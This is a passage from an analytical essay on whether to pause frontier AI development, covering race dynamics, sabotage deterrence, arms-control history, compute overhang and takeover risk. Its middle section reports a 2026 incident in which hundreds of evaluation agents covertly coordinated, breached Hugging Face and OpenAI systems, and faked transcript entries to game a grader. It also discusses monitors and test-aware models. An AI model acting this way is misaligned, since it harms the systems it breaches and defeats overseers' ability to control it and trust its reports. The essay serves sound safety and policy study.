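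Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt this. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, in which case they won't fight a war to prevent it. But leaders who don't take it seriously are also unlikely to take precautions against losing control of it, which raises the risk of a takeover.

A race makes loss of control more likely because it creates pressure to cut corners on safety, makes governments more secretive and discourages scientists in rival countries from working together. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that officials might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Arthur Compton of the Manhattan Project, by contrast, put avoiding catastrophe ahead of winning the race.

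Rendall and colleagues show that a fair comparison of racing and slowing down has to include the dangers of both. They don't put numbers on the three risks, so they can't show that racing is more dangerous. They don't rely on a moratorium, because they expect better algorithms eventually to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. They suggest that steering the technology towards defence may be more practical than restricting it. They have most confidence in safety research that countries share, because no state gains if a rival loses control of its AI.

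### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

*Superintelligence Strategy* also proposes a way for rivals to restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Each state would watch for any project that might give a rival control over everyone else and threaten to disable it. Spies might corrupt a training run. If that failed, the state could launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and as a last resort it could bomb the data centres.

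If the threat of sabotage works, nobody has to carry it out. A government that expects its rivals to sabotage any attempt at dominance has little reason to make one, so the most dangerous projects stop even though the two sides don't trust each other. *Superintelligence Strategy* presents this partly as a description of how states would behave anyway, since a nuclear power is unlikely to let a rival build something that could overpower it.

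The main objection to this policy of sabotage is that it could start the war it is meant to prevent. A nuclear power retaliates after an attack, which is hard to mistake, but sabotage has to come before a superintelligence exists, so governments would have to judge from incomplete intelligence whether a rival was getting close. If they judged wrongly, they might attack an ordinary commercial data centre in a country with nuclear weapons.

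Credibility is also a problem. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that still looks harmless. But they think one might risk war if it saw that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The threat may therefore be least believable early on, when sabotage would be safest, and most believable when both sides are close to panic. Cyberattacks also might not stop a well-protected project, which would leave only more dangerous options.

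Sabotage could still play a limited part. If each side knew that the other might damage a secret project, both would have more reason to agree on limits and let inspectors confirm them. The agreement would then restrain them more than the threat of sabotage would, and clear rules about what each side could build would make a mistaken attack less likely.

### What arms control shows about restraint

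People usually compare the AI race to the nuclear arms race, but they draw opposite lessons from it. John Strand, who owns a cybersecurity company, recalls in *Pacing the Frontier* that the physicist Leó Szilárd described a doomsday bomb in 1950 to show where nuclear weapons could lead. Strand says the consequences eventually became serious enough for rival nations to start discussing limits. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

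The first attempt at international control of nuclear weapons failed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international body. The United States would have given up its bombs only once the system was working, but the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first. Moscow had reason to think the plan would preserve an American advantage, and Beijing now suspects the same of Amodei's proposal. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

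Later agreements show that bitter rivals can accept limits. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. The first treaty to limit long-range missiles followed in 1972, and it covered launchers, which each side could count by satellite. Neither treaty stopped the arms race, and the superpowers went on adding warheads into the 1980s.

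Promises proved less reliable where states couldn't check compliance. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and secretly ran a huge weapons programme for years afterwards. Being able to check compliance with an AI agreement therefore matters as much as getting the United States and China to sign one.

Safety cooperation has a better record. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues see this as a model for sharing alignment research. The comparison is imperfect because these devices don't make a bomb more powerful, whereas a technique that makes an AI system follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful to an army or a company. The United States would therefore have to decide which methods it could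 safely share.

AI also differs from nuclear weapons in ways that make restraint harder. Unlike nuclear weapons, which earned no profits, frontier AI supports companies worth more than a trillion dollars, and the same systems have both civilian and military uses. Governments also have less time. Thirteen years passed between Szilárd's warning and the first test ban, and both superpowers built hydrogen bombs in the meantime. When Amodei warned about AI agents taking over the internet, he gave governments six to twelve months.

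The nuclear record comes from a race that people survived, so it can't show how likely survival was. The superpowers reached their agreements after coming close to war and learning from it how destructive a full nuclear exchange would be. Governments might not get a similar chance to learn if an AI system had already escaped human control.

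## How would a pause lower the risk of AI takeover?

A pause delays the day when someone builds an AI system powerful enough to take over. It makes a takeover less likely in the long run only if something improves during the delay. Supporters hope for more alignment research, better testing and monitoring, less pressure on developers to cut corners, and laws that the public has had time to debate. Each hope depends on assumptions that could be wrong, and an incident from July 2026 is relevant to most of them.

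### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

That month, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

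OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The test's creators estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks the flaw offers no way to reach the flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work in isolation from one another. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

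| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages for other agents by naming folders in a shared software store. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. |
| 9 | Agents confirmed a way to calculate the flags without using the flaws. They also broke into a rented cloud computer, which gave them easier access to the internet. |
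| 10 | One agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online and posted them for the others. |
| 11 | The same agent made a Hugging Face server release internal files. By about 16:00 another agent was running its own commands there, and hundreds had joined in. |
| 12 | At about 01:30 many agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why. Others went on to reach private records and code. |
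| 13 | Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained. |

The agents gained nothing by attacking, because they already had the flags and OpenAI's grading program would have given them full marks. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the grader to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the grader worked. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 gave this as a reason.

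The agents also worked for one another. One that called itself PHASEONE[big] handed out hundreds of assignments. It had other agents recruit volunteers for experiments that were likely to ruin the volunteers' own scores, and several agreed because the results would help the group. Agents also learned to fake entries in their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contain such fakes, all of them small trials that were easy to spot. The agents were trying to fool the grader, and METR found few signs that they were trying to hide from people.

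Many agents recognised that the attack fell outside their task. One refused to take part. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of some private data because that would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access). Such doubts rarely changed what the agents did. METR's search found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none tried to.

The trouble started earlier and lasted longer than those six days. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents had been leaving one another messages since May. After Hugging Face shut them out, agents turned to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster by 19 July, when a security alert exposed them. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also hacked four other services, without naming them. According to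 Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), Anthropic later discovered that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

METR's account has one serious weakness. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the attackers' point of view, and METR can't rule out that they lied. The dates and the number of messages are therefore more reliable than the findings about motives.

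The attack is strong evidence of misalignment but much weaker evidence that AI agents have the power a takeover would need. The agents acted together on a large scale in ways that nobody at OpenAI had intended. But they were trying to get a passing grade, several of their most ambitious schemes failed, and Hugging Face revoked their access. A pause would stop developers from giving agents like these more power while the misalignment remained unsolved.

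### AI systems that do AI research

How much time remains depends partly on how quickly AI speeds up its own development. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build its successors. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

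The two figures measure different things. Anthropic's is a share of all its research work, which people still supervise, and it relies on ratings by the company's own models. OpenAI's is a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over. Neither shows how much faster research now goes. As a simple illustration, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. At 90 per cent, it would go ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come late, when there was least time left to react.

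AI may not automate AI research soon. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If people still have to choose the questions and judge the answers, progress can't accelerate as quickly, and a pause is less urgent.

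A pause could also be more useful if AI speeds up capabilities research more than alignment research. This may happen because much capabilities work aims to improve a measurable score, whereas a good deal of alignment research is open-ended. Safety would then fall further behind every month, and pausing capabilities work would give people a chance to catch up.

### What would researchers do with the extra time?

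Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently on their own and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. He writes that trying to solve their alignment problems felt like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models about what can go wrong, so he expects a lot from an extra year or two.

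Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disagreed at the time. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, wrote that researchers could already learn a huge amount from existing models, and that a modest step beyond them might be catastrophic. If everyone had shared his views, he would have paused AI development immediately. (He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

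Developers didn't pause in 2023, and no catastrophe has followed. A pause then would have kept researchers from the models that Amodei finds informative. In hindsight this favours his timing, but it doesn't show that continuing was safe, because a reckless decision can also turn out well.

Waiting for more useful models before pausing is risky, because a model becomes worth studying for much the same reasons that it becomes dangerous. Researchers can observe unauthorised cooperation only in agents that are able to cooperate. The July attack produced more than a thousand transcripts of such cooperation, but it also involved a real break-in at another company. Anyone who waits until models are as informative as possible will have to pause close to the point where they become dangerous, without knowing exactly how close.

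Research during a pause also has to carry over to stronger systems. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unknown agents. Both would have helped in the July incident, but OpenAI acknowledges that future incidents may look different. Nobody knows how long a general solution would take. Karnofsky thought that even decades might not be enough, because no one can predict when a scientific breakthrough will come. Amodei's guess of a year or two is more hopeful.

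### Time to test and monitor

The case for more testing is easier to check, because OpenAI has described which safeguards were missing in July. It already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these evaluations. OpenAI found that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The instructions and software around its public products can also reduce a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by more than a hundredfold.

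OpenAI used its slowdown in August to fill some of these gaps. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The company introduced much of this within weeks, so even a short pause can add useful protection.

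But a lack of time may not have been the main problem. One team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the outage the agents caused in early July didn't understand its significance. They opened a security incident on 5 July, and OpenAI approved new experiments two days later. A company in less of a hurry might have investigated more thoroughly. Better communication between teams might also have prevented the attack without any pause, and neither METR nor OpenAI blames competition.

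More testing lowers the risk of takeover only if the tests can reveal the fault. The agents' constant reasoning about the grader is a bad sign, because an agent that works out what a test rewards can behave well for as long as the test lasts. In July the agents guessed wrongly about the grader, but more capable ones might guess correctly.

### Less pressure and more time for politics

A pause reduces the pressure to cut corners only if competitors observe it too, because a company that stops alone can still fall behind. If companies know the pause will end in six months, they have a reason to spend those months preparing to race again, and may rush more than before when it ends. A pause that ends when developers meet a safety standard gives them a better incentive, because safety work becomes the quickest way to resume. This helps only if someone other than the companies decides whether they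 have met the standard.

Slower development would also give governments and voters time to decide what they want. Amodei argues that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that pacing development would leave more room for public deliberation. AI agents can now act much faster than governments can reach agreements. The agents in July went from their first message to running commands on Hugging Face's servers in less than three days, while arms-control agreements have taken years.

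A six-month pause might be long enough to pass a national law that legislators had already drafted, but hardly long enough to negotiate a treaty. Governments would also have to act while the pause lasted. If the pause made the problem look solved, they might put off the harder decisions until it ended.

### Pausing now or at a danger sign

An immediate pause is easy to explain and hard to game, and it doesn't depend on anyone recognising danger in time. A conditional pause comes later, so researchers can study stronger models first. It may also win wider support. Karnofsky hoped that people who thought the risks were remote would still agree to stop under certain conditions, because they didn't expect those conditions to arise soon.

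A conditional pause, which begins when models reach a set level of ability, has to leave a margin for error. Suppose that an ability becomes dangerous at 100 points and that models gain 5 points a month. Developers test every three months, and a test can underestimate a model by 10 points. A model could then gain 15 points between tests on top of the 10 that the last test missed, so the pause has to begin at a score of 75. If automated research triples the pace, a model could gain 45 points between tests, and the pause has to begin at a score of 45. Today's models might already be past that point, and if they are, a conditional pause would have to start now.

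OpenAI's handling of its Astra model came close to a conditional pause. The company tightened its controls in August because preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. Acting when danger can't be ruled out is safer than waiting for proof of it, especially when tests are as inconclusive as those that led Anthropic to rewrite its policy.

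But OpenAI reached this judgement on 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra played no part. Either the attacking model was below the Critical level, or nobody had recognised that it was above that level. Either way, a pause that began only when a model might be Critical would have come too late to prevent the attack.

### A pause leaves existing systems running

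Halting the training of stronger models on 7 July wouldn't have prevented the attack either, because OpenAI was evaluating models it had already built. OpenAI first responded by stopping frontier models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. This differs from a pause in training and addresses a different risk.

As a made-up example, suppose developers plan four new generations of AI over two years, and creating each one carries a 3 per cent chance of takeover. Existing systems add a 1 per cent chance for each year they run. Without a pause, the chance of avoiding a takeover over the two years is 0.97⁴ × 0.99², or about 87 per cent, so the risk is about 13 per cent.

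During a two-year pause, nobody creates a new generation, and the risk falls to 2 per cent. That remaining 2 per cent comes entirely from existing systems, which the pause doesn't touch. When it ends, developers still want to build the four generations:

| Scenario | Risk per new generation | Years until the fourth generation's first six months are over | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | 3% | 2 | 13.2% |
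| Two-year pause, nothing learned | 3% | 4 | 15.0% |
| Two-year pause, risk cut to a third | 1% | 4 | 7.7% |

A two-year pause in which nobody learns anything would slightly raise the total risk of takeover, because existing systems would run for two more years before developers took the same dangerous steps. To offset this, the pause would have to lower the risk posed by each new generation from 3 to about 2.5 per cent. Even a permanent pause would leave a risk of almost 10 per cent over a decade if existing systems stayed as dangerous as they are now.

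The risk from existing AI models could change during a pause. Better monitoring and less access to important computers could reduce it. But existing models can also become more dangerous without a new training run. Karnofsky warned that better tools and techniques can make a finished model more capable. If thieves had copied the model, its developer could not restrict the stolen copy. A pause that covers only large training runs would still allow people to improve these tools and techniques and to use stolen models.

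### If safety can keep up without a delay

Some developers expect safety to improve along with capability. OpenAI, for example, thinks AI models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If that is right, a pause would also delay better defenses. The July findings offer some support for this view, since the AI-based monitoring system that OpenAI introduced afterwards would have raised the alarm before the breach.

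METR's experience is less encouraging. Its investigators needed AI to read the transcripts because people couldn't keep up, and the AI they used was unreliable and possibly compromised. OpenAI also improved some of its monitors with hindsight, so they may do worse against new kinds of misbehaviour. AI oversight makes a pause unnecessary only if developers can trust the overseer, and making it trustworthy is itself an alignment problem.

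Other critics think a takeover is unlikely. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, points out that institutions adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Such failures make organisations cautious about giving AI control of anything important. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and then become capable enough to overcome such limits.

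The July attack weakens the argument from slow adoption, because the agents got into Hugging Face through exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws, without anyone there choosing to adopt them. But breaking into servers falls far short of controlling an army or an economy, so the attack doesn't settle how likely a takeover is.

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on how likely a takeover is, even for people who accept every other step of the argument. If the risk is 10 per cent, a pause that halves it prevents a takeover in one case out of 20. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it does so in one case out of 2,000, with the same delay to new medicines and economic growth. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens summarises Narayanan and Kapoor as arguing that drastic measures against uncontrollable superintelligence will do harm if AI turns out to be normal.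 She answers that AI may well transform human life more than any earlier technology, and that this is reason enough not to plan as if it were normal.

### Putting resilience first

In November 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor, now writing with Rishi Bommasani, called resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, the most neglected defence against AI risks and said it must become central. They take frontier AI seriously as a transformative technology and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on alignment or on keeping the technology in a few hands.

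They criticise campaigners who treat slower progress as the main way to keep people safe, though they grant that slowing down can gain valuable time. They therefore disagree with supporters of a pause mostly about priorities. Resilience also addresses the danger from existing models, which a pause would leave in place. Patching software, guarding credentials and keeping backups would help against any hostile agent, whether it ran on a new model or an old one.

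People can't recover from a takeover, which is by definition irreversible, so resilience would have to work beforehand, by making it harder for AI systems to gain the money, computers and access they would need. It might stop a swarm like the one in July, but it is unlikely to be enough against a system that could outwit everyone defending against it. The less confident people are that such a system is far off, the more reason they have to want a pause as well as resilience.

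Governments have been slow to invest in resilience, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* acknowledges. Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* attributes this to the benefits being spread across society while the costs fall on a few organisations. Drawing on nuclear safety and pandemic planning, Mengesha recommends advance commitments, shared protocols and permanent forums where developers and others can coordinate a response.

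The July attack shows why it might help if AI companies could warn one another faster. Hugging Face cut off the agents on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't connect it to its own agents until 20 July. In the meantime, the agents had broken into OpenAI's research network. A pause would give companies time to set up a faster warning system, but they could also start on one without a pause.

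## Could a pause raise the risk instead?

Some critics argue that a pause would leave people in more danger than continued development would.

### A sudden jump at the end

Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. Better algorithms can accumulate in the same way. After a jump, researchers and governments would have to deal with a very capable system without having studied the weaker ones that would normally have come first. One developer might also pull far ahead of the rest. Katja Grace, who leans towards slowing AI down, accepts in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that this is plausible, and that using each advance as soon as it is available probably makes progress smoother and therefore safer.

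The size of the jump depends on how fast chips and algorithms improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability about sixfold a year. The two gains multiply (*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, 2020).

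Ho and colleagues combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability scale. The best models gain about 0.55 units a year on this scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Multiplying computing power by k adds 0.168 ln(k) units.

Suppose that for two years nobody trains anything more capable than today's best model, while chips and algorithms keep improving at their usual rates.

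1. Each dollar buys 1.3² = 1.7 times as much computing power.
2. Each unit of computing power achieves 6² = 36 times as much.
3. A training run on today's budget is therefore worth about 61 times as much as before.
4. That adds 0.168 × ln 61 = 0.69 units of capability, or about 15 months of ordinary progress, all at once.

The jump is larger if developers spend the two years buying chips. The computing power used in frontier training normally grows about 4.5-fold a year, based on figures from Ho and colleagues. The table shows what happens if computing power keeps growing at that rate, and if research slows down.

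| Algorithm research during the pause | Jump on today's budget | Jump if chips also accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 61-fold (15 months of progress) | 730-fold (24 months) |
| Half speed | 10-fold (8 months) | 120-fold (18 months) |
| Stopped | 1.7-fold (2 months) | 20-fold (11 months) |

In this calculation, overhang can cancel the delay from a pause, but it can't make dangerous AI arrive earlier than it would have without one. The added danger comes from developers making two years of progress in one jump.

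Ending the pause gradually would reduce that danger. If governments let developers work through a 15-month backlog over one year, on top of that year's normal progress, capabilities would grow at 2.25 times the usual speed. Spreading the backlog over three years would reduce that to 1.4 times.

The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone add 0.1 to 0.5 units of capability a year, which makes two years of algorithmic progress worth between 4 and 22 months. Tests on small models may also miss some of the gains. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) says that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. If so, a limit on training could hide part of the jump until the limit was lifted.

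Slowing research is harder than it sounds. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 and on computing power for experiments to the power 0.45. In this model, halving the pace of progress without reducing labour would require cutting that computing power by nearly 80 per cent. AI agents also count as labour, and they could keep looking for better algorithms throughout a pause in training.

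A pause would also need to restrict work on data, as well as algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. A ban on algorithm research that let companies keep improving their data might miss most of the gains.

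All of this assumes that a pause stops capabilities from advancing, which a cap on the size of training runs would not do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. He reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train.

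The estimates of Ho and colleagues imply that capabilities would still grow at a little over half the usual speed under a fixed ceiling. Developers would use better algorithms as they found them, so only extra chips could cause a jump when the ceiling was lifted. Because of this continued progress, a ceiling produces both less overhang and less delay than a true halt.

Overhang is a serious objection to a pause that doesn't restrict research and ends all at once, but a much weaker one if research slows too and the limits rise in steps.

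### Alignment research without stronger models

In 2023, opponents of a pause warned that it would leave alignment researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4 to test their ideas on. They compared this to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose system to study and worked mostly on theory. In the critics' view, little of that work proved useful. They added that many advances in alignment are also advances in capability, so it may be impossible to stop capability research while continuing alignment research.

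The models of 2026 weaken this objection considerably. If a pause began today, researchers could still study agents like those that attacked Hugging Face in July, which produced more transcripts than METR's investigators could read. Explaining behaviour that has already happened will take years, and much of that work needs no stronger model.

Kaplan's article contains evidence for a newer version of the objection, which is that stronger models may be easier to align. It is summarised in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese report. Anthropic put four models through the same later stages of training and then had an automated audit score their misbehaviour, with lower scores being better. The scores improved steadily from the smallest model to the largest:

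| Model | Misalignment score |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have scored well partly because it behaved better when observed.

He warns, based on this pattern, that a pause on pretraining alone could make models more misaligned. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning comes after it. If only pretraining were limited, companies would have a reason to take smaller models and train them much harder by reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning tasks, and a mistake in how even one of them awards points can teach a model to chase scores. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument,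 but the mechanism is credible, since the agents in July were also preoccupied with their grades.

Stronger models are also harder to monitor. According to 机器之心, Kaplan acknowledged that, as pretraining improves, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning somewhat less readable than before. Kaplan hopes that the models used as monitors will improve at the same rate. If they don't, today's models may be the best ones to study, because people can still follow much of what they are doing.

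The two sides disagree mainly about whether the faults of today's models resemble those that would matter in a takeover. If they do, researchers can make progress during a pause. If the dangerous faults appear only in much stronger systems, a pause mainly delays the study of them. Grace concedes that developers who can pause only for a limited time might do best to save the pause for later, when safety work may be more effective.

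### Handing the lead to less careful developers

Suppose a careful developer has a 70 per cent chance of building the first system capable of a takeover, and would then have a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. A careless rival has the other 30 per cent chance of being first, and would then have a 20 per cent chance of losing control. The total risk is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13 per cent.

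If the careful developer pauses alone, it halves its own risk to 5 per cent, but its chance of being first falls to 40 per cent. The total risk is then 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 20 = 14 per cent, slightly higher than before the pause, even though the careful developer is much safer. Critics in 2023 expected a partial pause to do further damage by driving the least cautious researchers to companies or countries that hadn't joined it.

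The best reply is that safety research can lower the rival's risk too. If what the careful developer learned also reduced the rival's risk from 20 to 15 per cent, the total would fall to 11 per cent. Grace gives a more extreme example, in which the rival spends nothing on safety and an unaligned system has a 7 per cent chance of causing disaster. A developer that puts everything into safety is certain to lose the race, but half of its safety work carries over to the winner. Grace finds that putting everything into safety is still the developer's best choice, even though the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse its victory.

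How much one developer's safety work helps its rivals depends on the kind of work. A published method for catching deception in AI models can help everyone if rivals can adopt it easily. Better security on a company's own servers does little to make a rival's AI safer, although it may stop a less careful group from stealing the company's model.

Anthropic took this gamble on a small scale. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, it delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. Amodei called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up about half the lead.

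A company could manage one pause alone, but it couldn't pause every few months unless its rivals also slowed down. A pause by one careful developer lowers the total risk only if that developer has enough of a lead, or if its research makes the others safer. A pause that includes every leading developer avoids this problem, though how far it must extend to Chinese companies depends on the disputed premises about China.

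### A pause that never ends

In 2011, after the Fukushima accident, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to close every nuclear plant in the country. Matthew Barnett used this case in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) to argue that a temporary halt to AI could also become permanent. He estimated a 10 to 50 per cent chance that legal restrictions would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date.

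Barnett thinks AI is especially prone to this. If the law requires developers to prove that a system is safe, and the main fear is that the system might hide its intentions, they may be unable to do so for decades. Because of overhang, a longer pause also means a bigger jump in capabilities when it ends, which gives governments more reason to extend it.

Other moratoriums did end, including two that Barnett himself lists: the 1974 halt to research on recombinant DNA and the 2014 halt to experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Grace thinks delay is finite by default, and finds the fear of a permanent stop hard to take seriously. But one of her own examples of societies holding back valuable technology shows that a ban can last for decades. The US banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year, from the 1970s to the 2000s.

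An indefinite ban on AI looks unlikely. The commercial and military pressure to resume AI development would be far greater than it was for a vaccine, and the Trump administration opposes even a slowdown. But a frightening incident could quickly make a ban more likely. The simplest protection against an indefinite ban is a pause law that expires unless legislators vote to renew it.

### Lives lost by waiting

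About 170,000 people die every day. Nick Bostrom, who helped write the 2013 race model, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a safe superintelligence could prevent most of these deaths, so a delay would also lead to deaths. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die.

In his simplest calculation, the average person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence immediately then increases expected lifespan as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, where x is the chance that the launch kills everyone. This is true for any x below 97 per cent.

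That figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. A pause only delays the launch, and Bostrom's results for delays are much less extreme. If risk falls during the wait, the best delay is usually a few years.

A rough version shows why. Assume that superintelligence would end nearly all deaths if it went well, and would kill everyone if it didn't. The 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's population. A year of waiting therefore saves lives if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Suppose the chance starts at 20 per cent and safety research removes a third of it each year:

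| Year of waiting | Risk at start | Risk at end | Reduction in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 6.7 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 8.9% | 4.4 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 5.9% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.9 |
| 7 | 1.8% | 1.2% | 0.6 |

On these assumptions, people should wait six years. A constant death rate that gives everyone a life expectancy of 40 more years is 2.5 per cent a year, about three times the real rate. At 2.5 per cent, waiting stops being worthwhile after three years. If safety research achieved nothing, each year of waiting would only add deaths.

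The assumptions favour the case for speed. Superintelligence might take decades to cure ageing, or might never do it. Existing AI can also help medicine during a pause, and Grace expects narrower systems to do a lot for longevity. Each of these reduces the loss from waiting and makes a longer pause worthwhile.

Bostrom's moral assumption matters even more: he deliberately counts only people alive today. Barnett points out that Bostrom, in an earlier essay that counted everyone who might ever live, concluded that a delay of over ten million years could be justified if it cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. Anyone who gives real weight to future generations will accept a longer pause than the table suggests. The 97 per cent figure also depends on treating a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone as no worse than killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the rest can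 live for centuries, which few people would accept.

The harm caused by delay is a strong argument against waiting for perfect safety, but only a weak one against a pause of a year or two, unless the risk is already low or the time would be wasted. Bostrom himself often favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. His plan works only if developers can keep such a system contained while they study it.

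### Who gains from the restrictions?

Rules that stop newcomers can protect the companies already in front. Critics revived this old complaint about regulation in 2026, as the leading AI companies began to ask for limits on their own industry.

One of Anthropic's requests shows how hard motives are to judge. Laws in California and New York apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Since June, according to 机器之心, Anthropic has asked lawmakers to lower this threshold to 10²⁵. The change would extend the laws to smaller companies, which can less easily afford the paperwork, but also to more of Anthropic's own models, since most of this year's fell below 10²⁶.

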